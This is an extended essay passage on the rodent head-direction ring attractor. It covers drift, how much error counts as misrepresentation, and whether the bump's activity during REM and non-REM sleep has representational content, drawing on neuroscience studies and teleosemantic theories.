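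It is less clear whether the drifted signal is decoupled. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski explain decoupling by comparing a person who follows familiar landmarks through a city with a stranger who follows satellite navigation. The landmarks control the first walker's choices, while the stranger's choices depend partly on what happens inside the device. In darkness the ring no longer receives input from landmarks, and the bump's position depends on what the ring has stored. But the head's movements still drive the bump from moment to moment, so the bump is decoupled from the landmarks but not from the head.

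Error detection is the condition the ring is most likely to fail, for the same reason that resets are weak evidence. One reply is that the condition is too strict. A rotated bump can make a rat steer wrongly even if the rat never finds out, and neither Shea's theory nor Millikan's requires error detection. Facchin could answer that without it, the ring is only like a compass needle that is sometimes off. But we naturally call a compass needle wrong, at least when someone is steering by it.

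The sceptical conclusion would be a bigger problem for some theories than for others. Artiga (2026) explains that the notion of structural representation is supposed to pick out processes that we can't easily explain without representations, and so to answer philosophers who would eliminate the concept of representation. If the ring isn't a structural representation, that answer loses a promising example. On a teleosemantic theory, the drifted bump could still be false, because its content depends on the ring's function.

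Tyler Burge, whose scepticism Shea discusses, doubts the teleosemantic theories themselves. He thinks they set the bar for representation too low and attribute content where it explains nothing. The rat case suggests a partial answer, since a false heading explains why a healthy animal in familiar surroundings walks confidently past its own refuge. But one could also explain this without falsehood, by saying that the bump and the refuge's stored direction were no longer aligned. Shea responds that this explanation leaves out what several such cases have in common. The neurons may be in different states on each trip, yet the rats miss the refuge for the same reason, and we can state that reason only by relating the neurons to the outside world.

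### How much error is too much?

Suppose the drift had left an error of 5° instead of 37°. If the bump's content is that the head points at exactly 187°, a 5° error makes that content false. But an error of a hundredth of a degree would also make it false, so the content would almost never be true.

We could make the content less precise, so that the bump represents the head as pointing within, say, 10° of 187°. A 5° error would then no longer count as misrepresentation, but a 37° error still would. But it is hard to justify any particular margin. If the refuge has an entrance 20 centimetres wide, a rat one metre away can be off by nearly 6° and still get in, whereas a rat two metres away can be off by only about 3°. A 5° error therefore lets the rat in from one metre but makes it miss from two, even though the bump's content presumably doesn't change with the distance to the refuge.

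The content can't be very coarse either. If the bump at 187° meant only that the head points somewhere in the southern half of the compass, it would be true, because the actual heading of 150° is in that half too. But a rat with a 37° error does worse than one with a 5° error, and the coarse content is true in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

Shea's solution is to let the correspondence be approximate. Animals succeed with internal states that roughly match the world, so a rough match is enough to explain their success. The content should be about as precise as the match that helped them succeed in the past. If several slightly different contents fit equally well, Shea accepts that the content is indeterminate to that extent.

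Gładziejewski and Miłkowski likewise treat both resemblance and success as matters of degree. They add that a closer resemblance improves success only up to a point, because greater precision takes more time and resources. An animal whose refuge has a wide entrance would gain little from a ring accurate to a tenth of a degree.

On this graded view, the bump represents a fairly definite heading more or less accurately. An error of 5° is slight and one of 37° is large, but there is no sharp line between them where misrepresentation begins. Whether an error is large enough to matter depends on the task, as in Cummins's distinction between the size of an error and its seriousness.

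The bump might also represent how reliable it is. If later circuits used the drop in network gain in darkness as a measure of uncertainty, the content might be closer to "187°, give or take 40°". A heading of 150° would fall inside that range, so the bump would be imprecise but not false. To support this reading, researchers would need to show that animals rely less on the bump when its gain is low, for instance that they search more widely for the refuge.

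An error of 5° is also hard to establish from a single reading, because Ajabi and colleagues' decoder was typically off by more than that even in the light.

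## What the ring does during sleep

In darkness the inner ear still senses head turns. During sleep the head is still, so the ring has neither landmarks nor turns to follow. If head-direction cells only relayed signals from the senses, we would expect them to stop firing during sleep or to fire without coordination.

SPUD's developers used recordings from a team that had tested this prediction in 2015. The team's mice foraged for 30 to 45 minutes and slept in their home cages for about five hours. In three of the seven mice, the team recorded from the postsubiculum as well as the thalamus. They used the animals' movements and brain rhythms to distinguish REM sleep, in which the eyes dart and the muscles go slack, from slow-wave (non-REM) sleep, which makes up the rest of a mouse's sleep.

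### Cells that keep their relative angles

While the mice were awake, two head-direction cells tended to fire together if their preferred directions were less than 60° apart, and at different times if they were further apart. The same held in REM and slow-wave sleep. The cells were still firing as a group, with a bump of activity about 60° wide moving among them.

If the bump is real, it should also show up in cells not used to locate it. The team decoded the virtual heading from thalamic cells, then used it in place of the measured heading to calculate tuning curves for cells in the postsubiculum. In both stages of sleep, the curves closely resembled those from waking. Thalamic firing also predicted when postsubicular cells would fire, and some pairs of cells had the short, fixed delays expected from a direct connection. So the thalamic signal probably still reaches the cortex while the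 mouse sleeps.

The timing of the spikes also shows how fast the bump moves. If two cells prefer directions 90° apart and the bump travels at 45° per second, one cell fires about two seconds after the other. At 450° per second, the gap is a fifth of a second. By this measure, which needs no decoder, the bump moved about as fast as in waking during REM sleep, and about ten times as fast during slow-wave sleep.

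None of this is replay in the strict sense, which requires activity during sleep to resemble an experience more closely after the animal has had it than before. Cells with fixed connections would keep their relative angles in any sleep, whatever the mouse had done that day. An earlier recording from the postsubiculum had found no replay of waking sequences, although the 2015 team suspected that its half-second decoding window was too coarse to detect any.

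### REM sleep keeps the ring

SPUD's developers found that the population traced a ring again during REM sleep, and that this ring was almost identical to the waking ring when they plotted the two together. Rubin and colleagues also found a loop in REM sleep.

REM sleep is a good test of the ring attractor model because no landmark or head turn controls the bump's position. If the network favoured some directions, the bump would move quickly towards them and stay there longer. Instead, it spent about the same amount of time at every angle, and the size of its movements did not depend on where it was.

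The model also predicts that activity pushed off the ring should return to it. To test this, SPUD's developers divided the space of activity into small boxes and averaged the movements in each one. The movements nearly cancelled out on the ring, but off the ring the average movement was larger and tended to point back towards it. It often had a sideways component too, so the activity did not always take the shortest way back.

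They could not tell whether the connections responsible lie within the thalamus or in longer loops through other regions. *Coherent dynamics of thalamic head-direction neurons irrespective of input* addresses this question by recording and manipulating the thalamic cells' input pathway, which starts in the lateral mammillary nucleus. It reports that the thalamic cells stay coordinated regardless of that input.

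### A random walk around the ring

A waking mouse that has begun to turn its head usually keeps turning the same way for a moment. In REM sleep, SPUD's developers found almost no relation between the direction of one step of the bump and the next. They could see the difference in how the squared change in angle grew with time:

steady turn at speed v: (change in angle)² = v²t²

random walk: average (change in angle)² = Dt

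When the time doubles, the first quadruples and the second only doubles. Waking data followed the first pattern over short times, and REM data followed the second.

In one mouse, D was 1.1 rad²/s. After one second the variance would be 1.1 rad², and the standard deviation

√1.1 ≈ 1.05 rad ≈ 60°

In the other two mice with enough cells for this analysis, D was 0.52 and 1.3 rad²/s, which gives typical movements of 41° and 65° in one second. D was fitted to the first 200 milliseconds, over which the first mouse's bump typically moved 27°, so the one-second figures assume that the bump's mean squared displacement keeps growing at the same rate.

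In degrees, 1.1 rad²/s is about 3,600 deg²/s, nearly 150 times the value for the regular simulated fly compass in darkness. At that rate, a bump that starts at north has a 39% chance of being within 60° of north four seconds later, compared with 33% for a bump at a random angle. A bump in REM sleep therefore loses nearly all trace of its starting angle within a few seconds, whereas a bump drifting in darkness can stay useful for minutes.

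The random walk is consistent with the finding that the bump moves at near-waking speed, because speed over a fraction of a second doesn't show whether the bump keeps moving in the same direction. In four seconds, a bump turning steadily at 60° per second travels 240°, while a random walk that typically gets 60° from its starting point in one second typically gets only 120° from it.

The SPUD paper first considered irregular firing in the ring's own cells as a cause of the bump's movement, and used a matched network model to estimate how far it could move the bump. The real bump diffused 20 to 50 times faster than the model predicted. Noise that is independent in each cell has little effect on the bump because it is spread over as many dimensions as there are cells. In a network of 1,000 cells, only about a thousandth of the noise's variance lies along the ring, and the network's connections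 cancel the rest.

Noise that arrives through the turning signals moves the bump much more effectively, because those signals push every cell in the pattern needed to rotate it. When SPUD's developers added rapidly changing noise of this kind to their model, at about the strength of waking turning signals, the model's bump moved as fast as the real one. This suggests that the ring received false turning signals during REM sleep, although the developers inferred those signals from the model and did not record them.

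### Non-REM sleep turns the ring into a cone

In these thalamic cells, the ring survives during REM sleep but not during non-REM sleep. SPUD's developers found that the points from non-REM sleep formed a cone, with no lasting loop.

In non-REM sleep, the points representing the network's activity form a cone. The bump's angle changes around the cone, and the network gain, which rises and falls slowly in this stage, decreases from the rim to the tip. Activity is highest at the rim, where the waking and REM ring sits, and the cells are almost silent near the tip. States of low and moderate activity fill the space inside the rim, so the cloud of points no longer has a hole in the middle.

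The cone could have formed without any change in the cells' wiring, because the same ring attractor model produced one when the input common to all its cells weakened by varying amounts. The angle around the cone also agreed with the virtual heading from decoders fitted to waking activity, except when activity was low and the angle was hard to read.

A decoder that returns only an angle flattens the cone onto the ring, which can disguise how the activity moves. Seen from above, the cone is a disc with its tip at (0, 0) and its rim one unit away. The activity might cross this disc from one side to the other in equal steps, passing close to the tip.

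| Position seen from above | Distance from tip | Decoded angle | Change in angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 1.00 | 5.7° | – |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.51 | 11.3° | 5.6° |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.10 | 90.0° | 78.7° |
| (−0.5, 0.1) | 0.51 | 168.7° | 78.7° |
| (−1, 0.1) | 1.00 | 174.3° | 5.6° |

The movement is smooth and straight, but the decoded heading barely changes, leaps through nearly half a circle, and then barely changes again.

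SPUD's developers found two kinds of movement when they followed the activity across the whole cone. Sometimes it wandered within a small region, like a random walk. At other times it swept across the cone in a consistent direction, about eight times as fast as in waking. Decoders fitted to waking activity had mostly missed this pattern and made non-REM movement look like a fast random walk.

The eightfold figure is not directly comparable with the tenfold speed from 2015, because movement across the cone includes changes in total activity as well as in angle. Flattening cannot account for all of the tenfold speed either, since the 2015 team also obtained it from spike timing. The evidence for sweeps comes from only two mice. A third had enough cells, but its non-REM activity stayed too close to the tip of the cone.

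The sweeps tended to occur during sleep spindles, bursts of brain rhythm at around 12 cycles per second. Other research had linked spindles to sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts in the hippocampus that many researchers think help to consolidate memories. *Precise coupling of the thalamic head-direction system to hippocampal ripples* (Viejo and Peyrache, 2020) recorded the thalamus and hippocampus together and found that head-direction cells settled on a stable direction immediately before a ripple. The two findings could both be right, because the SPUD study compared the bump's movement with spindle strength in one-second bins, which are too long to show whether the bump pauses just before a ripple and sweeps before or after.

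Grid cells, unlike the head-direction cells of the thalamus, can keep the shape of their activity in non-REM sleep. The activity of a module of grid cells traces a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because the cells' firing pattern repeats in two directions across the floor. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* reports signs of a torus in five of six modules in REM sleep and in four of six in slow-wave sleep. The only module without a torus in either stage had just 72 recorded cells, which may have been too few to reveal one. Part of the difference from the thalamus might come from how the two analyses handled moments of low activity.

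### Eye movements that match virtual turns

When a waking mouse turns its head, its eyes usually jump in the same direction. Senzai and Scanziani (2022), in *A cognitive process occurring during sleep revealed by rapid eye movements*, asked whether the rapid eye movements of REM sleep go with movements of the bump in the same way. They recorded 30 to 72 head-direction cells in the thalamus of each of six mice. Mice sometimes sleep with their eyes open, so small cameras fitted to the animals' heads could film both eyes.

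While the mice were awake, about 95% of the eye jumps went in the same direction as the decoded head turn. The researchers then applied the same decoder to 68 minutes of REM sleep, in which the eyes moved about half as far as in waking but about twice as often.

Because the eye movements came close together, the researchers first selected those with no other movement in the preceding 400 milliseconds and in which both eyes moved at least two degrees in the same direction. They called these leading movements. When the eyes jumped clockwise, the virtual heading tended to turn clockwise too, and larger jumps went with larger virtual turns. This held in all six mice.

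Eye movements that came soon after another usually went the opposite way, back towards the centre of the eye's range. Within 400 milliseconds of a leading movement, the eye had returned about two-thirds of the way, but the virtual heading had not turned back. An observer who matched every eye movement to a virtual turn would therefore often get the direction wrong.

The match is based on 330 leading eye movements, about 5% of the 6,689 recorded in REM sleep. It does not show whether the eyes move the bump, the bump moves the eyes, or a third process moves both.

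### Turn commands from the superior colliculus

A likely third process is activity in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct turns of the eyes and head. Senzai and Scanziani (2024), in *The brain simulates actions and their consequences during REM sleep*, recorded from its left side in eight mice. They found that 170 of 350 neurons, which they called turn cells, changed their firing around the time of a head turn while the mice were awake. Most turn cells fired more for clockwise turns than for counterclockwise ones, as expected on the left side, which mainly drives turns to the right.

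While the mice were awake, clockwise turn cells often fired together in bursts, and the mice were 2.4 times as likely to turn clockwise when a burst began. Similar bursts occurred slightly more often in REM sleep, although the head no longer moved.

In five mice, the researchers recorded thalamic head-direction cells at the same time. Of 79 turn cells, 61 changed their firing around virtual turns. Cells that preferred clockwise turns in waking generally preferred clockwise virtual turns in REM sleep, with a correlation of 0.75 between the two preferences. Virtual turns were larger around spikes in a joint burst than around other spikes.

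To test whether the colliculus causes virtual turns, the researchers silenced its right side in four mice with tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve impulses. If each side drives turns towards the opposite side, the intact left side should then cause mostly clockwise turns. In REM sleep, the virtual heading did turn clockwise much more often than before, sometimes through several full circles in a row.

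This is good evidence that the colliculus influences the bump during REM sleep, but weaker evidence that each burst produces its own turn. Silencing one side might instead create a steady imbalance, like the constant false turning signal b in the drift equation, which would also carry the bump clockwise. Briefly stimulating one side during REM sleep and checking whether a virtual turn follows each time would distinguish the two possibilities. The statistical test also treats REM sleep episodes as the samples, and all 105 came from the same four mice.

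The colliculus has no direct connection to the anterodorsal nucleus, but Senzai and Scanziani suggest that copies of its commands reach the head-direction circuit through the brainstem or the cortex. The inner ear can't be responsible, because the head is still. Feedback from the eye muscles can't be responsible either, because mice lack the sensors there that could detect eye movements.

They propose that the waking brain might use such copies to predict a new heading before the head has finished turning, and then correct the prediction with signals from the inner ear. During REM sleep, this correction would have to be switched off, because the signal that the head had not moved would otherwise keep cancelling the virtual turns. They infer this from the bump's continued movement, and did not record any correction signals.

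### Random steps can have causes

Senzai and Scanziani concluded in 2022 that virtual turns were part of a coordinated process and not an uncorrelated random walk of the head-direction system. They were right that the ring does not move in isolation, but whether the bump follows a random walk depends only on how each of its steps relates to earlier ones. Suppose the colliculus sent commands to turn left or right, chosen by coin toss, and each command moved both the eyes and the bump. Eye movements would then predict every virtual turn, but the bump would still follow a random walk.

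According to the SPUD study, a signal from outside the ring was pushing the bump round it. The colliculus could supply at least some of that signal.

Virtual turns alone also don't count against a random walk. In the 2024 experiments, a change of heading counted as a turn if it was faster than 100° per second. A random walk with D at 1.1 rad²/s typically moves 27° in 200 milliseconds, an average of about 134° per second, so at that resolution it would often pass the threshold by chance. But chance would not produce the match between those turns and the activity of the eyes and the colliculus.

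There may still be a real disagreement about timing. If a virtual turn lasts a few tenths of a second, as a real one does, several successive steps should go in the same direction. In the SPUD analysis, this tendency faded within about 40 milliseconds in REM sleep, compared with about 100 in waking. Virtual turns may be brief, or they may make up too little of REM sleep to affect the average. Senzai and Scanziani leave open whether virtual turns unfold at the same pace as real ones. Measuring how long the steps keep the same direction, separately for periods with and without bursts in the colliculus, could settle the question.

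### Side-to-side sweeps

Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, recorded hundreds of neurons at once in rats. In the parasubiculum, which sends signals to grid cells, they found direction cells whose joint activity pointed alternately to the left and right of the head, switching sides about eight times a second in step with the theta rhythm.

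The direction was typically 20° to 30° to one side of the head. At the same time, the position decoded from grid cells swept outwards from the rat in roughly the same direction. These sweeps differ from those across the non-REM cone, which are changes in the activity of thalamic cells and need not correspond to any path through space.

The alternating cells appear to be separate from classical head-direction cells, which followed the measured heading in the same recordings. If a decoder applied to the parasubiculum gives a direction 25° to the left of the head, the compass has not necessarily drifted, because the same cells will probably signal a direction to the right an eighth of a second later.

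Vollan and colleagues also recorded nine rats during sleep. They measured alternation by counting how often, over three successive directions, the signal went one way and then back. It did so in 86% of cases in waking, 70% in REM sleep and 52% in slow-wave sleep, compared with 50% expected by chance. The regular alternation had therefore almost disappeared in slow-wave sleep, but grid cells still produced sweep-like paths in line with the direction signal.

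In REM sleep, the quick sweeps branched off a slower imagined path that extended several metres over tens of seconds. The sleeping rat's head wasn't moving, so the researchers smoothed the decoded direction and used the result as a virtual heading to compare the sweeps with. The sweeps alternated from one side of this heading to the other, much as waking sweeps do around the real head direction.

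This regular alternation differs from the random walk in the thalamus, where one step hardly predicted the next. The two findings come from different cells in different species, so they need not conflict. A virtual heading could wander at random while another population's activity alternated from one side of it to the other. Testing this would require recording both populations in the same sleeping animal.

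The purpose of the sweeps is less clear. In waking rats on narrow tracks, they extended over the edges into places the rats had never visited, so they can't simply retrace old journeys. Vollan and colleagues simulated an agent that aimed each sweep at the area its earlier sweeps had covered least, and it soon began alternating between left and right. The researchers therefore suggest that sweeps are an efficient way to sample the surroundings, whatever the animal's goal.

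Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, found a closer connection to goals. Five rats had to reach an unmarked platform in a maze by repeatedly choosing between two neighbouring platforms. The layout often forced the rats to move or face away from the goal, so the researchers could distinguish the goal's direction from those of movement and the head. Sweeps decoded from hippocampal place cells pointed towards the remembered goal more consistently than in either of the other directions. This alignment with the goal was stronger in the last five seconds before a correct choice than before a wrong one, even after the researchers accounted for the rat's distance from the goal. When the goal moved, the sweeps pointed more towards the new one than the old one.

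The difference could come from the brain region or from the task, since Vollan and colleagues' rats were mostly foraging for scattered food and had no fixed goal. Yu and colleagues recorded only waking rats, so their result is not evidence that sweeps in REM sleep point to anything the animal is seeking. Researchers could test whether they do by teaching rats a new goal and comparing the REM sweeps before and after.

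The evidence linking the colliculus to plans also comes from waking animals. Wilhite, Frank and Scanziani (2026), in *Coordination of turn-related activity in the superior colliculus with locomotor dynamics*, found that turn cells in mice running through a Y-shaped maze fired in time with the animals' steps and in coordination with hippocampal activity representing possible paths ahead. If the same coordination continued in REM sleep, virtual turns might follow an imagined route, and the bump's path would be less random than it looks from thalamic activity alone.

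### Other head-direction areas and flies

Head-direction cells in the thalamus may keep their waking correlations during sleep unusually well. In the postsubiculum, some head-direction cells also respond to the animal's location. *Transformation of the head-direction signal into a spatial code* compared pairs of cells that respond weakly to location with pairs that respond strongly. The weakly responding pairs kept their waking correlations in both REM and non-REM sleep, but the strongly responding pairs kept them much less well. Thalamic pairs kept theirs almost perfectly. Each postsubicular group had only about 35 pairs, but the result is plausible because cells that combine heading with other information have more inputs that can change when the animal falls asleep.

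The postsubiculum looks much like the thalamus where location plays little part. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* reports that pairs of head-direction cells in the postsubiculum kept their waking tendency to fire together or at different times during REM sleep.

Researchers believe that during sleep the head-direction system sends signals that support memory formation in regions near the hippocampus (Viejo, 2024, *Sharp waves of the head-direction system*). The stable directions before ripples would fit this idea. But a well-timed signal could help form memories even if its angle didn't matter, so the timing alone doesn't show that those regions read the bump as a direction.

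Sleep research in flies has focused more on the compass's inputs than on how its bump moves. *Sleep regulation in Drosophila*, a 2026 review, describes R5 neurons, which promote sleep and excite the fly's compass neurons. This connection grows stronger the longer the fly goes without sleep. *Network synchrony creates neural filters promoting quiescence in Drosophila* reports that slow waves synchronise R5 neurons with others that promote walking, and that the two networks send opposing inputs to the head-direction cells. This makes the fly less responsive to what it sees, so the compass appears to be one of the places where sleep weakens the effect of the senses on behaviour.

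*Neural drift during rest drives walking direction and memory consolidation in Drosophila* (2026) links resting activity to later behavior in flies that had learned a navigation task. Resting flies are not always asleep, so the result may not apply to sleep. But if a shift in the bump during rest changes the direction a fly later walks, a consumer can act on a heading signal that changed while the animal was still.

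## Judging whether sleep activity has content

A mouse is in REM sleep with its head pointing at 30°. Its activity bump is strong, and a decoder fitted while the mouse was awake gives a virtual heading of 200°. The offset is +170°, close to the maximum of 180°. We can read this state in four ways.

| Reading | What the state at 200° is | How the head at 30° bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| False report | A representation of the present heading | It makes the state false by 170° |
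| Content-free dynamics | A result of wiring and noise | It doesn't |
| Simulation | A representation of a heading in some imagined or remembered scene | It doesn't, though the state could be false of the scene |
| Upkeep | Exercise that maintains or adjusts the circuit | It doesn't |

If the state is a false report, some process in the sleeping brain should treat 200° as the head's current direction, and any evidence of the head's real direction that reaches the brain should pull the bump towards 30°. If the activity is content-free, the bump may still move in step with other activity, but nothing should depend on its angle, so moving it to 290° would make no difference to the mouse during sleep or afterwards.

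If the sleep activity simulates a heading, that heading should fit the turns and positions that other circuits signal at the same time, and some process should use it as a direction in the simulated scene. If the activity is maintenance, the mouse should benefit from it, but not because of what the angle represents. In that case, losing the activity for several nights might make the compass less accurate, but adding 90° to every angle would do no harm.

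Simulation and upkeep are hard to separate because simulating can be a way of learning. *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming* (Hobson, Hong and Friston, 2014) proposes that the brain has an innate generator of virtual reality, which experience turns into a predictive model of the world. A pilot in a flight simulator is learning, and the runway on the screen still stands for a runway. On the upkeep reading, the ring's activity in REM sleep is more like a runner's stretch before a race, which is also preparation but doesn't stand for anything.

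### What the ring's survival leaves open

All four readings predict the ring that Rubin and colleagues, among others, found in REM sleep, so finding it does not help us choose between them. Wiring that produces the ring in waking should also produce it in sleep, whether or not the activity represents anything.

In REM sleep the bump moves round the ring and spends about the same amount of time at every angle. For any fixed head direction, the average error is therefore 90°, and the bump is within 10° of the true heading only one-eighteenth of the time. An animal that relied on the bump for its present heading would do no better than guess, so it is hard to see how natural selection could have favoured that use during sleep.

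A defender of the false-report reading could reply that the state gets its content from its use in waking and keeps that content overnight, just as a stopped clock still shows ten past four and is wrong for anyone who looks at it. That may be so, but the reading then depends on whether anything in the sleeping brain uses the state, as a person uses a clock.

### Coordination without content

In REM sleep, the bump's turns coincide with eye movements and with bursts of turn commands in the superior colliculus. This is strong evidence that the bump doesn't wander in isolation from the rest of the brain. It is weaker evidence that the bump's activity has content, because connected parts move together whether or not they represent anything. If a mechanic lifts a car off the ground and presses the accelerator, the wheels spin and the speedometer rises together, just as they do on the road, but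 the car isn't simulating a journey.

In *A New Test for an Old Theory About Dreams*, Yong (2022) reports a similar objection from Sara Aton, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan. Aton argues that head and eye movements are so tightly coupled in waking that we shouldn't expect them to uncouple in sleep, and that their coupling doesn't show that a mouse perceives a dream world. Massimo Scanziani told Yong that the same findings could be described either as coordinated activity that strongly resembles waking or as a dream. But only the second description implies that the activity presents a scene. The first is also compatible with upkeep, and even with content-free activity that has a common cause.

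Silencing one side of the colliculus also doesn't establish whether sleep activity has content, because the recordings would look the same whether the brain was simulating a spin or an unbalanced input was pushing the activity bump around the ring.

Senzai and Scanziani also cite people with unilateral neglect, whose brain damage makes them disregard one side of space. Their rapid eye movements during sleep are lopsided too, which fits the idea that the same internal model of the world operates in waking and in sleep. The lopsidedness also fits a simpler explanation, that a damaged circuit favours one side whenever it is active.

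Mark Blumberg, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa, has proposed a form of the upkeep reading in which the brain sends signals to the muscles during REM sleep, making limbs and whiskers twitch, and uses the resulting sensations to refine its control of the body. Blumberg points out that REM sleep is longest in newborns of species whose young are relatively helpless. These newborns have much to learn about their bodies and presumably little to dream about. People born blind also move their eyes in REM sleep, although they don't dream visually.

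REM sleep in newborns is good evidence that REM sleep does something besides produce dreams, but the ring's activity could still gain a further function in adults. The evidence from blind people counts against the idea that the eyes scan a dreamed picture, but not against virtual headings, since blind mice have a working compass. Blumberg's account is harder to apply to head turns than to twitches, because a twitching whisker provides feedback while a still head doesn't, and neither do a mouse's eye muscles. Any upkeep of the ring would therefore have to come mainly from exercising connections within the brain.

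### Turning or facing?

Suppose we add 90° to every virtual heading in a recording. A bump that moved from 200° to 230° now moves from 290° to 320°, but the turn is still 30° clockwise. For any constant c,

(θ₂ + c) − (θ₁ + c) = θ₂ − θ₁

The correlations between virtual turns and eye movements or turn commands would stay the same if every heading were shifted by the same angle. They can therefore support the content "turning 30° clockwise", but they can't favour "facing 200°" over "facing 290°".

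The figure of 200° is also uncertain, because Senzai and Scanziani fitted their decoder while the mice explored an open arena, but the mice slept in their home cages. The bump can line up differently with different surroundings, so a state that decodes to 200° by the arena's calibration might correspond to 110° in the cage. The misrepresentation would then be off by 80°, not 170°. Fitting a second decoder in the cage just before the mouse falls asleep would correct for this difference, but it wouldn't show which surroundings, if any, the sleeping state represents.

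Vollan and colleagues' recordings from sleeping rats are the best evidence for content about direction, because they relate direction to position. The team decoded a direction from cells in and around the parasubiculum and a path from grid cells, using tuning fitted in an open arena the same day. In REM sleep, the grid cells' sweeps pointed on average about 18° from the decoded direction, compared with 92° in shuffled data. In slow-wave sleep the figures were 14° and 87°. If 90° were added to the decoded directions but not to the sweeps, the two would no longer match. So when the direction signal is at 200°, the position signal tends to move towards 200° on the rat's map.

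The match would remain if the directions and the map rotated together, so it shows how the directions relate to the map but not to any particular room. Most of the cells involved are also those that alternate between left and right during waking, not classical head-direction cells, so we can't assume that the thalamic ring relates to position in the same way.

Vollan and colleagues also found evidence of wiring that could produce the match. They looked for pairs of cells in which one fired reliably a few milliseconds before the other, a sign of a direct connection. Direction cells seemed to connect to cells tuned to both direction and grid position, usually with similar preferred directions. Those cells seemed to connect in turn to ordinary grid cells whose firing locations were shifted in that same direction. Activity at 200° would therefore push the position signal towards 200°, whether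 the animal was awake or asleep. The pairs were rare (144 of about 130,000 for the first connection and 188 of about 49,000 for the second), and their angles varied widely.

This wiring could explain the match without appeal to content, but it is also the kind of wiring a consumer of the direction signal would need.

### What would count as a consumer in sleep

The main consumer of the drifted signal in darkness is the system that steers the mouse, and a sleeping mouse doesn't steer. But Baker and colleagues point out that a state's immediate effect may be on memory, which guides behaviour later. Grid cells and the hippocampus could therefore be consumers of the ring's activity during sleep, even if that activity doesn't affect the mouse's behaviour until the next day.

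A teleosemanticist who follows Millikan would say that sleep activity has content only if its effect on memory benefits the animal and the benefit depends on the angle matching something.

Suppose food lies at 200° from a mouse's nest. During REM sleep, the mouse's head points at 30°, but the bump sits at 200° while the position encoded by its grid cells moves from the nest to the food. This strengthens a stored link between the route and the direction. The next day the mouse sets off at 200° and finds the food. It succeeds because the bump's angle during sleep matched the direction of the route, regardless of where its head pointed, so the sleeping state had content about that route.

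If the bump sat at 290° during the same imagined journey, the mouse would store the wrong direction and set off 90° away from the food. Its sleep activity would then have misrepresented the route. So sleep activity can misrepresent something even if it doesn't represent the sleeping head's direction, just as a chess program's look-ahead routine can miscalculate a future position.

If the mouse had benefited equally whatever the angle, the activity would have been upkeep. If the mouse hadn't benefited at all, the consumer theorist would have no reason to say the activity had content.

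The experiments described so far do not demonstrate a benefit of the kind in this example, though there is some reason to think that REM activity could produce one. *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep*, a review, cites evidence that neurons activated by a novel sensory experience become selectively active again in REM sleep. It treats this reactivation as a plausible basis for changes at synapses, but the neurons were not head-direction cells.

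### Does sleep mute error correction?

The bump keeps moving in REM sleep while the head is still. Senzai and Scanziani infer that something must suppress the inner ear's corrections to the heading predicted from turn commands.

The inference is reasonable if the circuit compares the prediction with what the inner ear reports. But it might simply add the two sources together. Suppose it gives each half the weight. In waking, a 60° turn moves the bump by

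0.5 × 60° + 0.5 × 60° = 60°

and in REM sleep the same command moves it by

0.5 × 60° + 0.5 × 0° = 30°

The still head neither adds to the total nor cancels any of it, so the bump can move without muting. If the circuit does make a comparison and sleep mutes the error signal, the same command should move the bump the full 60°.

We could therefore compare the sizes of real and virtual turns after similar bursts in the colliculus. Senzai and Scanziani found that cells associated with larger real turns were also associated with larger virtual ones, but that correlation could hold even if every virtual turn were half the size of the matching real one.

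Even if a direct recording showed that error signals are muted, the sleep activity could be interpreted in more than one way. A satellite navigation device in demonstration mode does not use the satellites and sends an imaginary car along the route. A device with a broken aerial cannot use them either, and the position it shows is wrong if the driver is relying on it. Both devices lack correction, but they differ in what the position is used for. Muting specific to REM sleep would be some evidence against the false-report reading, because the circuit would not then be set up to track the head. But sleep dulls the effect of the senses in general, so the muting might have nothing to do with simulation.

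### Content without assertion

Someone who says "Suppose the shop is shut" represents the shop as shut without claiming that it is, so they haven't made a mistake if it is open. Philosophers call such content entertained, rather than asserted or believed. For the simulation reading to hold, the ring must similarly represent a heading of 200° without representing it as the actual head's heading.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) reviews a related debate among philosophers about human dreams. Descartes remarked that he had often dreamed of sitting dressed by the fire when he was undressed in bed. If dreams are hallucinations that we believe, he was mistaken each time. Ernest Sosa argues that dream beliefs are imagined, not real. Jonathan Ichikawa agrees, and holds that dream images are also a product of imagination. On their view, Descartes was no more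 mistaken while dreaming than a reader is while absorbed in a novel.

The false-report reading of the REM ring roughly parallels the hallucination view of dreams, and the simulation reading roughly parallels the imagination view. But a bump of ring activity isn't a belief, and mice can't report their dreams, so we need a test that works for circuits. One option is to count a heading as asserted when the processes that act on the present heading use it, and as merely entertained when only other processes use it.

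The paralysis of REM sleep may block only the last step in acting on the virtual heading, so the mouse's stillness doesn't show, by this test, that the heading is only entertained. Some people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who lose this paralysis, run or fight off attackers in their sleep, and their dream reports often match what they did. This suggests that the dreaming brain issues ordinary motor commands that normally fail to reach the muscles. If the same is true of mice, the processes that act on the present heading might be using the virtual heading. This is probably the best argument for the false-report reading, although a person can also act out a fight without believing the attacker is real, as stage actors do.

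The philosopher Jennifer Windt's work on dreaming complicates the idea of simulation. Windt suggests that eye movements may help to generate dream images rather than scan images that are already there. The ring's simulated heading might similarly follow from turn commands, which would fit the effect of silencing the colliculus. Such a simulation would be made up as it went along, and it could have content without copying any earlier journey.

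Windt also emphasises that the sleeping body affects dreams. In one set of experiments, pressure from an inflated cuff on the leg led some sleepers to dream of wearing strange shoes, and another to dream of seeing someone else's leg being run over. We might call the first dream a misperception of the sleeper's own leg, but the second is harder to describe that way. So a bodily cause doesn't determine what a dream is about. By the same reasoning, if the position of a sleeping mouse's neck influenced its virtual heading, this alone wouldn't show that the virtual heading was about the actual head.

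### Why offline use matters

Many philosophers treat offline use, the use of a state when the thing it stands for is absent, as a mark of representation. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya explain why with a row of dominoes. The first tile knocks over the second, which knocks over the third. Saying that the second tile represents the fall of the first would add nothing, because the second tile's own fall already explains why the third one falls. By contrast, a state that can occur without the thing it stands for can help an animal remember, imagine or predict, and it can also be wrong.

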